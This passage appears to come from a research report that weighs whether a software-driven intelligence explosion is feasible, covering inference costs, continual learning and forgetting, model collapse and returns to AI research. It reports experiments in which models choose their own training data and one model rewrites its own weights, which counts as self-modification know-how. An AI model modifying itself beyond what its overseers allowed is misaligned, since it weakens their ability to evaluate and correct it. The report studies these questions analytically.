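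Tokens are also a poor measure of work. The benchmark figure counts what the models wrote, whether or not they did the job as well as a researcher would have. Newer models often need fewer tokens for the same result. An agent can also use millions of tokens and achieve nothing. Naam reported that token use at OpenAI grew far faster than the number of experiments. Epoch AI counts workers only for tasks that AI can already do, so the 7 million workers it counts couldn't replace 7 million employees.

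Finally, the calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert will cost no more to run than the models of today. The first such AI might be larger, or might have to think for longer. Suppose the company keeps 95 percent of its capacity for customers, a day's research takes ten times as many tokens as the benchmark suggests, and each token needs ten times as much computation:

| Assumptions | Equivalent researchers |
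|---|---|
| The original calculation | 20 million |
| Customers get 95 percent of capacity | 1 million |
| A day's research also takes ten times as many tokens | 100,000 |
| Each token also takes ten times as much computation | 10,000 |

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so the AI workforce would still be much larger if only one of these assumptions failed. If all of them failed this badly, the AI and human workforces would be similar in size. Each extra researcher working in parallel also adds less than the one before, so even 20 million would not make research thousands of times faster.

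But the supply of computing power is growing. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's chips can run 4.6 times as much agent work as a year earlier, although their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This growth comes from buying chips, so it would help an intelligence explosion that lasted a year or two much more than one that lasted a week.

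### The same ability gets cheaper

The price of AI work also falls when the same ability needs less computation. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games over time. It fell by about 47 percent a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079 of the original price).

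In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year for mathematics and 7 to 10 a year for games.

The price of a new ability falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for an ability that no competitor offers. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, which doesn't let anyone run more copies on the same chips. A reader suggested the opposite, that investors may be subsidising the low prices.

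Only the part of the fall in the price of running a model that comes from better software is relevant to a software-driven intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial fraction of earlier price falls to software and some to better hardware. If software alone cut the cost of running each AI researcher to a fifth in a year, the same chips could run five times as many.

The cost of OpenAI's recent models fell even faster than the 13-fold average. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, cost $3.26 per task on the Intelligence Index, a collection of tests. By the end of that month, GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point lower for $0.72 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15 percent of Astra's cost per task.

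GPT-6.2 Sol's overall score doesn't reflect its weakness at coding, which matters for AI research. On Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, it scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, which was already two points behind GPT-6 Astra. Much of the drop came from a test that involves answering questions about code, where the new model left out key facts more often. A company that replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Sol would save a lot of money but get a model that is somewhat worse at coding.

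### The best work can still get more expensive

Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argues that much of the recent progress in AI depends on heavy spending each time somebody uses a model. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers at a given length, and it can also teach the model to make good use of much longer reasoning. Ord thinks the longer reasoning has contributed most of the gains. He found that reasoning became about 30 times as long in the step from an ordinary language model to an early reasoning model.

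A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for reasoning on every task, so a model that was cheap to train can still be expensive to use. At $40 per million tokens, an answer that takes 10,000 tokens costs 40 cents, and one that takes 300,000 costs $12.

Ord also compared how much extra reasoning and extra reinforcement learning help, using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics test, 100 times as much reasoning raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Such increases were affordable while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training, but they become very expensive once it makes up most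 of the training.

Agents may have the same problem. They can do longer and longer tasks, but *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which introduces Ord's essays, says the cost of those tasks may be growing even faster than their length. Suppose doubling the length of a task triples its cost. After five doublings, the task is 32 times as long and costs 243 times as much, so the AI costs 7.6 times as much as before for each hour of human work it replaces. If this continued, the AI would eventually cost more than the person.

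Prices in the wider market support part of Ord's case. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Zhu's halving differs from the 13-fold fall partly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu tracks prices across the market. Zhu's index also changes a lot when he leaves out tests that may have leaked into training data, so neither rate is very exact.

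Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the high cost of a new ability doesn't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million, and the cost had fallen about threefold even though each token was more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

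The reply also questions Ord's comparison of training with reasoning. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and there were few data points. In other research, changing the training method more than doubled the gain from extra reinforcement learning. These are good reasons to doubt the figure of 10,000, but they don't refute Ord's main point. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that the first users have to pay for them.

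### How both can be true

Ord is mostly describing the cost of the hardest work that AI can do, and Epoch AI the cost of work that AI could already do last year. Suppose the price of a fixed ability falls tenfold a year, while each year's hardest task costs twice as much as the hardest task of the year before did when it was new:

| Task | Cost in 2026 | Cost in 2027 | Cost in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
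| The hardest task of 2026 | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| The hardest task of 2027 | Out of reach | $2,000 | $200 |
| The hardest task of 2028 | Out of reach | Out of reach | $4,000 |

Any given task gets cheaper over time, but the most advanced work costs more each year. OpenAI's models showed both trends within a month. GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times the token price of GPT-5.6 Sol and cost $3.26 per task, up from $1.99 for Sol. Less than three weeks later, GPT-6.1 Sol had nearly the same ability as Astra at $0.72 per task.

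If a fixed level of ability is enough for all the research, the workforce of AI researchers can grow about as fast as the price of that ability falls. But if every round of improvement needs the newest and most expensive model, the company may be able to run no more researchers than before, though they will be better ones. Ordinary price falls would also help little in a FOOM that takes a week, because even a 13-fold fall per year makes the work only about 5 percent cheaper in that time. The AI would have to find savings much faster.

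### What an hour of one copy costs

The example model needs at least thirteen H100 chips to hold it. Sixteen would leave 280 gigabytes for conversations. Hyperstack's price for 32 of these chips works out at $2 an hour each:

16 × $2 = $32 an hour

At 5 gigabytes per conversation, the machine has room for 56 AI workers at once, which lowers the cost to about 57 cents an hour per worker. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so the machine's sixteen H100s together can read all the weights 54 times a second, and each worker can generate up to 54 tokens a second. At that speed, a worker writes the 500,000 tokens of a research day in about two and a half hours, for roughly $1.50.

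A company that owns newer chips might pay even less. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. That is $8.5 billion a year if the owner spreads the building cost over five years and ignores interest. If each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the centre holds 500,000 chips, and each costs about $1.94 an hour. The eight-chip machine from the earlier calculations would cost about $15.50 an hour and could run 256 workers for 6 cents an hour each.

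For comparison with people, Epoch AI puts a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour. A leading AI researcher costs much more. Suppose that one costs $1 million a year and works 2,000 hours, or $500 an hour:

| Who does the work | Cost of an eight-hour research day |
|---|---|
| Example model on rented H100s | About $1.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, output tokens at list price | $5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, output tokens at list price | $20 |
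| Software engineer at $75 an hour | $600 |
| AI researcher at $500 an hour | $4,000 |

The figures for AI are too low for most real work, because an agent also has to reread its instructions, files and earlier results at every step. If it rereads 100 tokens for each one it writes, the reading adds $20 a day at Astra's discounted price of 40 cents per million tokens. If the work also takes ten times as many tokens, the total reaches $400 a day, which is close to an engineer's pay but still a tenth of the researcher's.

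Even a copy that has all sixteen H100s to itself costs $32 an hour, less than the engineer. If a model can do a researcher's job, running costs would therefore have to be far higher than today's before people were cheaper. The 2021 objection holds for an AI that needs thousands of dollars' worth of reasoning to match a day's human work, and the first AI to reach a new level of ability may need that much.

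A company that wants to run a million more AI researchers next month may have more trouble getting the chips than the money. It can divert chips from serving customers, but it also needs chips for the researchers' experiments.

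## Whether a model can update itself without forgetting

A million copies of a frozen model all have the same knowledge. If one finds something useful, the others can use it only if it goes into shared notes or into the weights. Sceptics doubt that a model could keep adding discoveries to its own weights, because training a network on something new tends to make it worse at what it could do before.

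### Forgetting with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights. It multiplies each weight by a separate input and adds the results. The weights start at (1, 1). Task A requires an output of 2 when the inputs are (1, 1), which the model already gives. Task B requires an output of 3 when the inputs are (1, 0). The model gives 1, so it needs training.

Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. In task B the second input is 0, so only the first weight changes. It rises until the answer is right, which leaves the weights at (3, 1). On task A the model now outputs 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2, so learning task B has made it forget task A.

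The model had enough capacity for both tasks. With weights of (3, −1), it would give 3 − 1 = 2 on A and 3 on B. Training missed this solution because nothing in task B's data caused the second weight to change.

For a network of any size, a standard approximation gives the damage that new training does to an old task:

rise in old-task loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

The loss measures how badly the model does on the old task. θ is the list of all the weights, Δθ is the list of changes to them, and Δθᵀ is Δθ written as a row so that the product is a single number. H, the Hessian, is a square table whose entries measure how sharply the old task's loss curves as each pair of weights changes. The approximation assumes that the model had finished learning the old task and that the changes are small.

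If task A's loss is half the squared error, every entry in its H is 1. Moving from (1, 1) to (3, 1) is a change of (2, 0), and the formula gives ½ × 2² = 2. Moving from (1, 1) to (3, −1) is a larger change, (2, −2), but the formula gives ½ × (2 − 2)² = 0. Forgetting therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. For the example model with a trillion weights, H would have 10^24 entries, so developers can't calculate it in full and have to avoid the harmful directions without knowing exactly which they are.

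### What the usual remedies cost

The most direct remedy is replay, which means mixing old training data with the new. If the two-weight model trains on A and B together, every rise in the first weight creates an error on A, which pushes both weights down a little, and training settles at (3, −1). But replay takes extra computation, and if half of the examples are old, learning the new task takes roughly twice as long. Replay also protects only the abilities that the old examples exercise, and a language model has too many abilities for anyone to list.

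Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, doesn't need the old data. It estimates how important each weight was for the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. In the two-weight example, both weights are equally important to A. If the penalty is as strong as the pull of task B, the weights settle at (2, 1), and the model gives 3 on A and 2 on B, each off by 1. The penalty applies to each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that lowering one weight would make up for raising the other.

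Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small add-on. Suppose a block of weights has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million weights. Developers can train two thin blocks, one 10,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 10,000, and add their product to the original. That takes 320,000 new weights, or 0.32 percent of the original number. Removing the add-on restores the old model exactly, but the add-on can still disturb old abilities while it is in use. If every skill has its own add-on, the system needs a way to choose among them. At 0.32 percent of the example model, each add-on would take up 3.2 gigabytes of memory, so the eight-chip machine that had room for 280 conversations would have room for about 170 workers with their own add-ons.

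Keeping notes outside the weights avoids this kind of forgetting, and companies already do it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude stores information about its users in a separate database, and compares Claude to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects such notes to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It points out that leading companies already train their models to summarise long conversations in order to continue them, which takes the same skill as keeping notes.

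Notes cost money every time the model reads them. At GPT-6.2 Astra's discounted price, rereading 100,000 tokens of notes at each of 100 steps costs $4. Some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are also hard to put into words, so notes are a poor substitute for having learned them.

### Learning from the model's own answers

How much a model forgets also depends on whose answers it learns from. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Some versions imitated worked answers from elsewhere. Others learned by reinforcement learning, writing their own answers and receiving a reward only for correct ones. The researchers then gave every version six unrelated tests, including ones on general knowledge, following instructions and writing code.

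At equal skill on the new task, the versions trained by reinforcement learning had kept nearly all their old abilities, while those trained by imitation had lost much more. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from imitation came with a sharp drop in other abilities.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller network that is shown a handwritten digit and has to answer with any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose that for a certain even digit, the network answers "2" 60 percent of the time, "4" 20 percent and an odd digit 20 percent. Reinforcement learning rewards any even answer, so it can remove the odd answers and raise "2" to 75 percent and "4" to 25 percent. If the network instead has to imitate a teacher who always writes "4", that answer has to go from 20 to 100 percent.

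The KL divergence measures how far a set of probabilities has moved. One version of it averages ln(new ÷ old) over the new probabilities:

reinforcement learning: 0.75 × ln(75 ÷ 60) + 0.25 × ln(25 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.22

imitation: 1 × ln(100 ÷ 20) ≈ 1.61

Both networks now always get this digit right, but the imitator has moved much further from where it started. In the experiments with the small network, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting when averaged over the old probabilities, and 93 percent when averaged over the new ones. The size of the weight changes, adjusted for each weight's importance to the old task, accounted for only 58 percent. Elastic weight consolidation is designed to limit roughly this adjusted size.

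However, reinforcement learning is not the only way to limit forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the imitating network on the correct answers that required the smallest possible shift, it forgot even less than the network trained by reinforcement learning.

In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but in its experiments forgetting tracked the KL divergence less closely. The correlation across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, which accounts for about 27 percent of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The KL divergence is therefore a useful but imperfect guide, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that nobody knows whether it works as well for the largest models.

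Reinforcement learning also limits how much a model can learn at once, because it can only strengthen answers the model already sometimes gives. If the right answer comes up once in a million attempts, the model needs about a million attempts for each success it can learn from. So the small steps that protect old knowledge also make the model slow to learn anything really new. This fits Byrnes's low estimate of how much reinforcement learning adds.

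### Three skills in a row

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, January 2026) describes a method meant to get the benefits of small steps when nobody can write a reward. It uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question, an expert's answer to it, and an instruction to respond in its own way. The student sees only the question and writes an attempt. Training then moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's.

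This works because a language model can use an example in its prompt well without any training. On a test of tool use, a model with 7 billion weights solved 42 percent of the problems by itself and 100 percent when it had the expert's answer. The researchers found valid reasoning in all 50 of the teacher's explanations they read, so it wasn't just copying. The teacher's answers also stayed fairly close to what the model would have written by itself, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by ordinary imitation.

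Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues then taught a single model to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medicine, one after another. The model learned each skill and kept the others when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary imitation its performance on each skill fell as soon as it began the next.

This is good evidence that updating a language model need not cause forgetting. But a researcher learns far more than three skills in a career, and small losses could add up over thousands of updates. The method also depends on being given good answers. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) notes that distillation generally needs a stronger teacher to improve the student, and here the expert's answer makes the teacher stronger. A model might produce such answers itself by solving problems slowly and checking the solutions, then train on them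 to solve similar problems quickly. That would work best in fields where a machine can do the checking.

### Models that write their own lessons

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues let a model decide what to train on. Their system, SEAL, gives a model with 7 billion weights a short passage. The model writes a list of things that follow from the passage, a program updates the model's weights by training on that list, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers tried five lists for each of 50 passages and kept the one that led to the best answers. They then trained the model to write lists like the ones they kept, and ran the whole process twice.

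They compared SEAL's lists with other training material, both for one passage at a time and for 200 passages together:

| Training material | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and a list by the same model before SEAL's training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
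| The passage and a list by SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, so most of the improvement came from how the model restated the facts. A small model also learned to write slightly better training material for itself than a much larger model wrote for it.

In another test, a model with 1 billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5 percent of the time, up from 20 percent before it had practised choosing. But the researchers used only eight puzzles, which they had picked because they knew the right settings would solve them. The best settings chosen by people solved all eight.

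When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to update a model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, although they didn't collapse. The updates used small add-on weights, which evidently weren't enough to prevent the forgetting. The researchers included nothing else to prevent it, so the result doesn't show how much a model would forget with better methods.

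SEAL is also a small example of recursive self-improvement, because the training made the model better at improving itself, though most of the gain came in the first two rounds. People designed the part that turns a lesson into new weights, and the model couldn't change it. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), which builds on SEAL, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the software around the model, but both projects let the model choose only its training data and some settings.

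In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) say that repeated changes to an AI system can wear away abilities it gained earlier. They call whatever proposes, tests and applies these changes the "improver". They warn that a series of better and better agents doesn't show that the improver has got better, since a fixed procedure could have produced them all.

### Whether a model can learn from its own output

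A model that trains on its own writing also risks model collapse, in which each generation copies the last one's mistakes and loses some of its variety. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) work out when this happens and argue that such training can't lead to an intelligence explosion by itself.

Call the old model's probabilities Q and its successor's R. If the successor trains only to predict text that the old model wrote, its expected loss is:

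expected loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's text, meaning how unpredictable it is, and the successor can't change that. D(Q‖R) is the KL divergence between the two models, which is zero only if they are identical. The best successor is therefore an exact copy. The proof is correct, but it assumes that nobody selects the better texts and that training has no other goal.

Real training makes things worse because it uses a limited number of samples. Suppose each generation draws N samples from the last and adopts their frequencies as its own probabilities. A standard measure of diversity, the chance that two random samples differ, is then multiplied on average by (1 − 1/N) each generation. With 1,000 samples it halves after about 690 generations, and with a billion samples after about 690 million. Average diversity would hardly change in the few generations that matter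 for FOOM, but rare outputs can disappear much sooner. An output with a one-in-N chance per sample has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from all N, and in this process it can never come back.

Fresh outside data can prevent the decline. Suppose a fraction α of each update comes from a fixed outside source and the rest from the current model. Each update then multiplies the remaining difference between the model and the source by (1 − α). If the fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink towards zero, yet after 99 updates only 1 percent of the original difference remains. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of it remains forever. The difference shrinks towards zero exactly when the sum of the fractions grows without limit. With limited samples, it is enough if the number of samples multiplied by α also grows without limit. The paper therefore rejects as too strong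 the claim that outside data must always make up some minimum share.

These results cover a model that learns by imitating its own output, and Zenil and colleagues explicitly exclude learning from an outside check on the results. A chess program can learn from its own games because the rules determine who won. A proof checker or a measurement of a program's speed can also provide such a check.

Results about model collapse can seem to contradict one another because researchers test different procedures. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which even a tiny share of AI-written text led to collapse, and adding more data stopped helping. Zenil and colleagues cite other work in which either keeping the old data or correcting the new data prevented the damage.

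According to the paper's subtitle, self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", which the paper defines as building and testing explicit structures such as programs, equations and causal models. The definition includes neural networks that do this. In the paper's view, systems such as Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra already do some of it, which makes them better candidates than pure language models, though still limited ones, for this work and for higher forms of induction (inferring general rules from examples).

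The argument is strongest where an AI has to improve its own tests. A chess program's goal is fixed, but an AI that chooses its own research problems, decides what counts as progress and judges the results could become more consistent with itself without becoming more correct. AI research has some protection against this, because an experiment can show that a new training method doesn't work even if the model predicted that it would.

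### Editing the weights directly

A model that edited only the weights responsible for a fault would need no training and might forget little. This was mostly speculation in 2023, but *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open model with 27 billion weights has done it.

The researchers gave the model its weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and the ability to run programs and test versions of itself. They blocked every ordinary training method. The model found that about 80 percent of its answers hit the token limit, while 96 percent of those it finished were right. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and looked for changes that would help it finish within the limit.

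The most successful edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points, to about 64 percent, mainly because fewer answers reached the token limit. In one case, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit.

The model also partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had filled eight rows of one block of weights with strong random noise, after which the copy solved nothing. The model wrote a program that compared the largest value in each block with a typical one, and it found the damaged block, whose largest weight was 1,397 times the typical size. It then capped the extreme values there and in 19 other blocks. The copy's accuracy rose from 0 to 33 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged block would have raised it to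 55 percent, so the changes to the other blocks did some harm.

Fan and colleagues call this a necessary step towards recursive self-improvement. The result is remarkable, but it is a small step because the model fixed a habit of not stopping rather than giving itself a new ability or adding knowledge. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included an independent check. Every session started from the original weights, so the edits didn't build on one another and no edited model went on to edit itself.

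A model's size seems to affect how well it can edit its own weights. In the same family, the model with 2 billion weights made no edit. Those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights and could no longer solve any problems. If the trend continues, the largest models of 2026 might be much better at editing themselves, but they would also have many more weights to understand.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model needs an adequate description of its own workings to modify itself completely, though not necessarily a record of every weight. They find only "quasi-introspection" in current models, which can monitor and report on some of what they do without full access to how they do it. The experiment by Fan and colleagues fits this finding, because the model could find an extreme value or a difference between two kinds of answer without needing to know how its weights produce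 mathematical reasoning.

### Whether FOOM needs self-updating

An AI company can train a copy of its model, test the copy on old and new tasks, and discard it if it has forgotten something important, so the model doesn't need to be able to change itself safely while running. A failed update wastes some computing power but leaves the original model intact. The company can also reduce forgetting by mixing old training data, which it still has, into the new training (replay), or avoid the problem by training a successor from scratch.

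This approach has advantages even if continual learning works well. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as training a model, freezing it, evaluating it and then deploying it. If the weights keep changing after the evaluation, the company is no longer running the model it tested. Updating a million copies separately would also leave it with a million different models, whereas a single update can give every copy what all of them have learned.

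Knowledge can pass from one generation of models to the next as text, code and experimental results. Students similarly learn from a physicist's papers without being able to copy the physicist's brain. Byrnes's thought experiment, in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed world, rules out this route by allowing no new training data. He could fairly reply that a successor benefits from its predecessors' papers only if the papers are right, though in AI research experiments can often settle whether they are.

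Forgetting is therefore a weak objection to an intelligence explosion that takes a year or two inside a company. It is a stronger objection to the older idea of a single AI that rewrites itself over a few days. That AI would have no time to train a successor, so it would have to rely on notes, changes to its harness and quick updates to its weights. In experiments so far, quick updates have added a few skills or facts, or corrected a particular fault.

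Better continual learning would still speed up self-improvement. An AI researcher that learned from each day's experiments could improve between training runs and pick up judgment that is hard to put into notes. The forum post *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that if the new techniques work at larger scales and no other major obstacle appears, the path to AGI may be shorter than people expect. The techniques have worked on models with 3 to 27 billion weights over three updates, but they still have to work on models a hundred times larger and over thousands of updates.

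## How long one round of improvement takes, and whether rounds get shorter

A round of improvement starts with an idea about AI and ends with a better AI that can work on the next idea. Until models can learn continually, even a superhuman research team may have to wait months for each stronger model.

### From an idea to a better model

A round has five stages. Researchers think of an idea, write the code, try the idea in small experiments, train a full-sized model, and test that model before they rely on it.

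AI can shorten the first two stages most easily, because they consist of thinking and writing. It may also be getting good at judging what to try. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic compared its model Claude Mythos Preview with human researchers on decisions in AI research, and the model did better 64 percent of the time. AI can shorten experiments much less, because they still have to run on chips.

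Computers can run thousands of test questions at once, but testing also requires somebody to work out why a model misbehaves, which is slower. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced OpenAI researchers can solve in hours or days, and that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI.

That leaves the training run. When Forethought looked at the question in March 2025, one to two years passed between one frontier model and the next, and the run itself took about three months. Suppose a round takes 12 months, including a three-month run, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast:

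3 + 9/10 = 3.9 months

The round is then about three times as fast, and it can't get more than four times as fast unless the run also gets shorter.

The stages overlap, because research continues while a model trains. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If a full run takes three months, either the work on the two models overlapped or the second was built on existing weights.

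### Why companies train for months

Frontier training runs can already last three months or more, and they have been getting longer, whereas FOOM requires them to get shorter. Using data on 38 large language models, Epoch AI found in July 2025 that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A longer run gets more computation out of the same chips, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

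But a long run has a cost. It commits the company to the methods and chips it had at the start, while a rival who starts later can use better ones. Suppose a company has to release a model on a fixed date and starts training s years before. It gets s years of computation, but with methods and chips that are s years out of date. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to:

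s × e^(−gs)

This is largest when s = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40. The best length is therefore 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. If frontier runs kept lengthening at the current rate, they would reach this limit around 2027. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gave an earlier estimate of 14 to 15 months.

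By the same formula, the best training runs would be shorter during an intelligence explosion. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and the chips stayed the same, g would be 10 × ln 3, or about 11, and the best length would be roughly five weeks. So the recent trend towards longer runs is weak evidence about how long runs would be if progress became much faster. Companies train for months partly because they lose less by waiting now than they would then.

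### When progress speeds itself up

To see whether rounds would get shorter, economists adapt a model of how ideas grow:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, measured by how little computation it needs for a given ability, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, the same researchers would improve the software by the same percentage every year, but when β is above zero, that percentage falls as the software gets better.

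Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A. Putting this into the equation, and writing c for a constant, gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer. Chan and colleagues express this as the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for progress to speed up. (In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β. The two quantities are different, but they exceed 1 in the same cases.)

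In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three branches of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Across the three, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long.

Chan and colleagues start with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements alone have been taking to halve the computation needed for training. The next doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and so on. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software is 512 times as efficient and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. At that speed, what was initially a year's progress would take about five weeks.

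If the sequence continued, infinitely many doublings would be complete by month 19. That is impossible, so r has to fall below 1 at some point, but the model doesn't predict when.

The starting pace matters as much as r. Cunningham and colleagues use an older estimate in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the first doubling would take 7.6 months and all nine would take about 29 months. But the calculation leaves out the immediate speedup that might come from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones.

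A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. Most models assume that researchers get in one another's way, with a λ of 1 or less. Forethought's figure in the earlier calculation about fast and slow copies was 0.75. We can mainly estimate the ratio of λ to β from steady growth in the past, but the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between them. If λ is 0.75 and r is still 1.39, β is 0.54 and the difference is 0.21. Progress then takes about 30 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17.

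### How little anyone knows about r

The 90 percent intervals for the three branches are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last rules out a slowdown in progress. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

The estimates could also be wrong in ways the intervals don't capture. Some past gains may have needed more chips as well as better software. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which helps a lot in large training runs but little in small ones. The true r would then be lower on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools around a model, and including these would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who had published in each field. This could make their estimates of r too high or too low, since important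 ideas often come from neighbouring fields.

Another difficulty is that r treats a better researcher and an extra researcher as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the two. Efficiency determines how much AI labour the chips can supply for tasks that AI can already do. Capability determines which tasks those are. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, L human researchers do the rest, and AI labour is unlimited, the most research they can produce together is:

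L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. At σ = 0 extra work can't compensate at all, and the formula becomes Newman's, in which automating 90 percent of the work multiplies the workforce by ten. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which raises the limit on that multiplier to about 370. A company gets near that limit only with an enormous amount of AI labour, so efficiency gains matter too.

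Tadepalli therefore calculates two returns, both of which have to exceed 1. The return for capability is 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the return for efficiency is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An intelligence explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

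This is the most careful of these estimates, and it puts the odds at about even. It leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training runs, which would probably lower the figure.

### If every doubling needed a new run

None of these models includes the time a training run takes. This report's own calculation, below, shows how much that could matter. It uses the same first doubling of 4.5 months and the same λ of 1.40, but assumes that every doubling requires a new three-month training run.

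With r at 1.39, the first two doublings take 4.5 and 3.4 months as before. The third would have taken 2.6 months, so the three-month minimum applies from then on:

4.5 + 3.4 + (7 × 3) ≈ 29 months

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Nine doublings with no minimum | Nine doublings with a three-month minimum |
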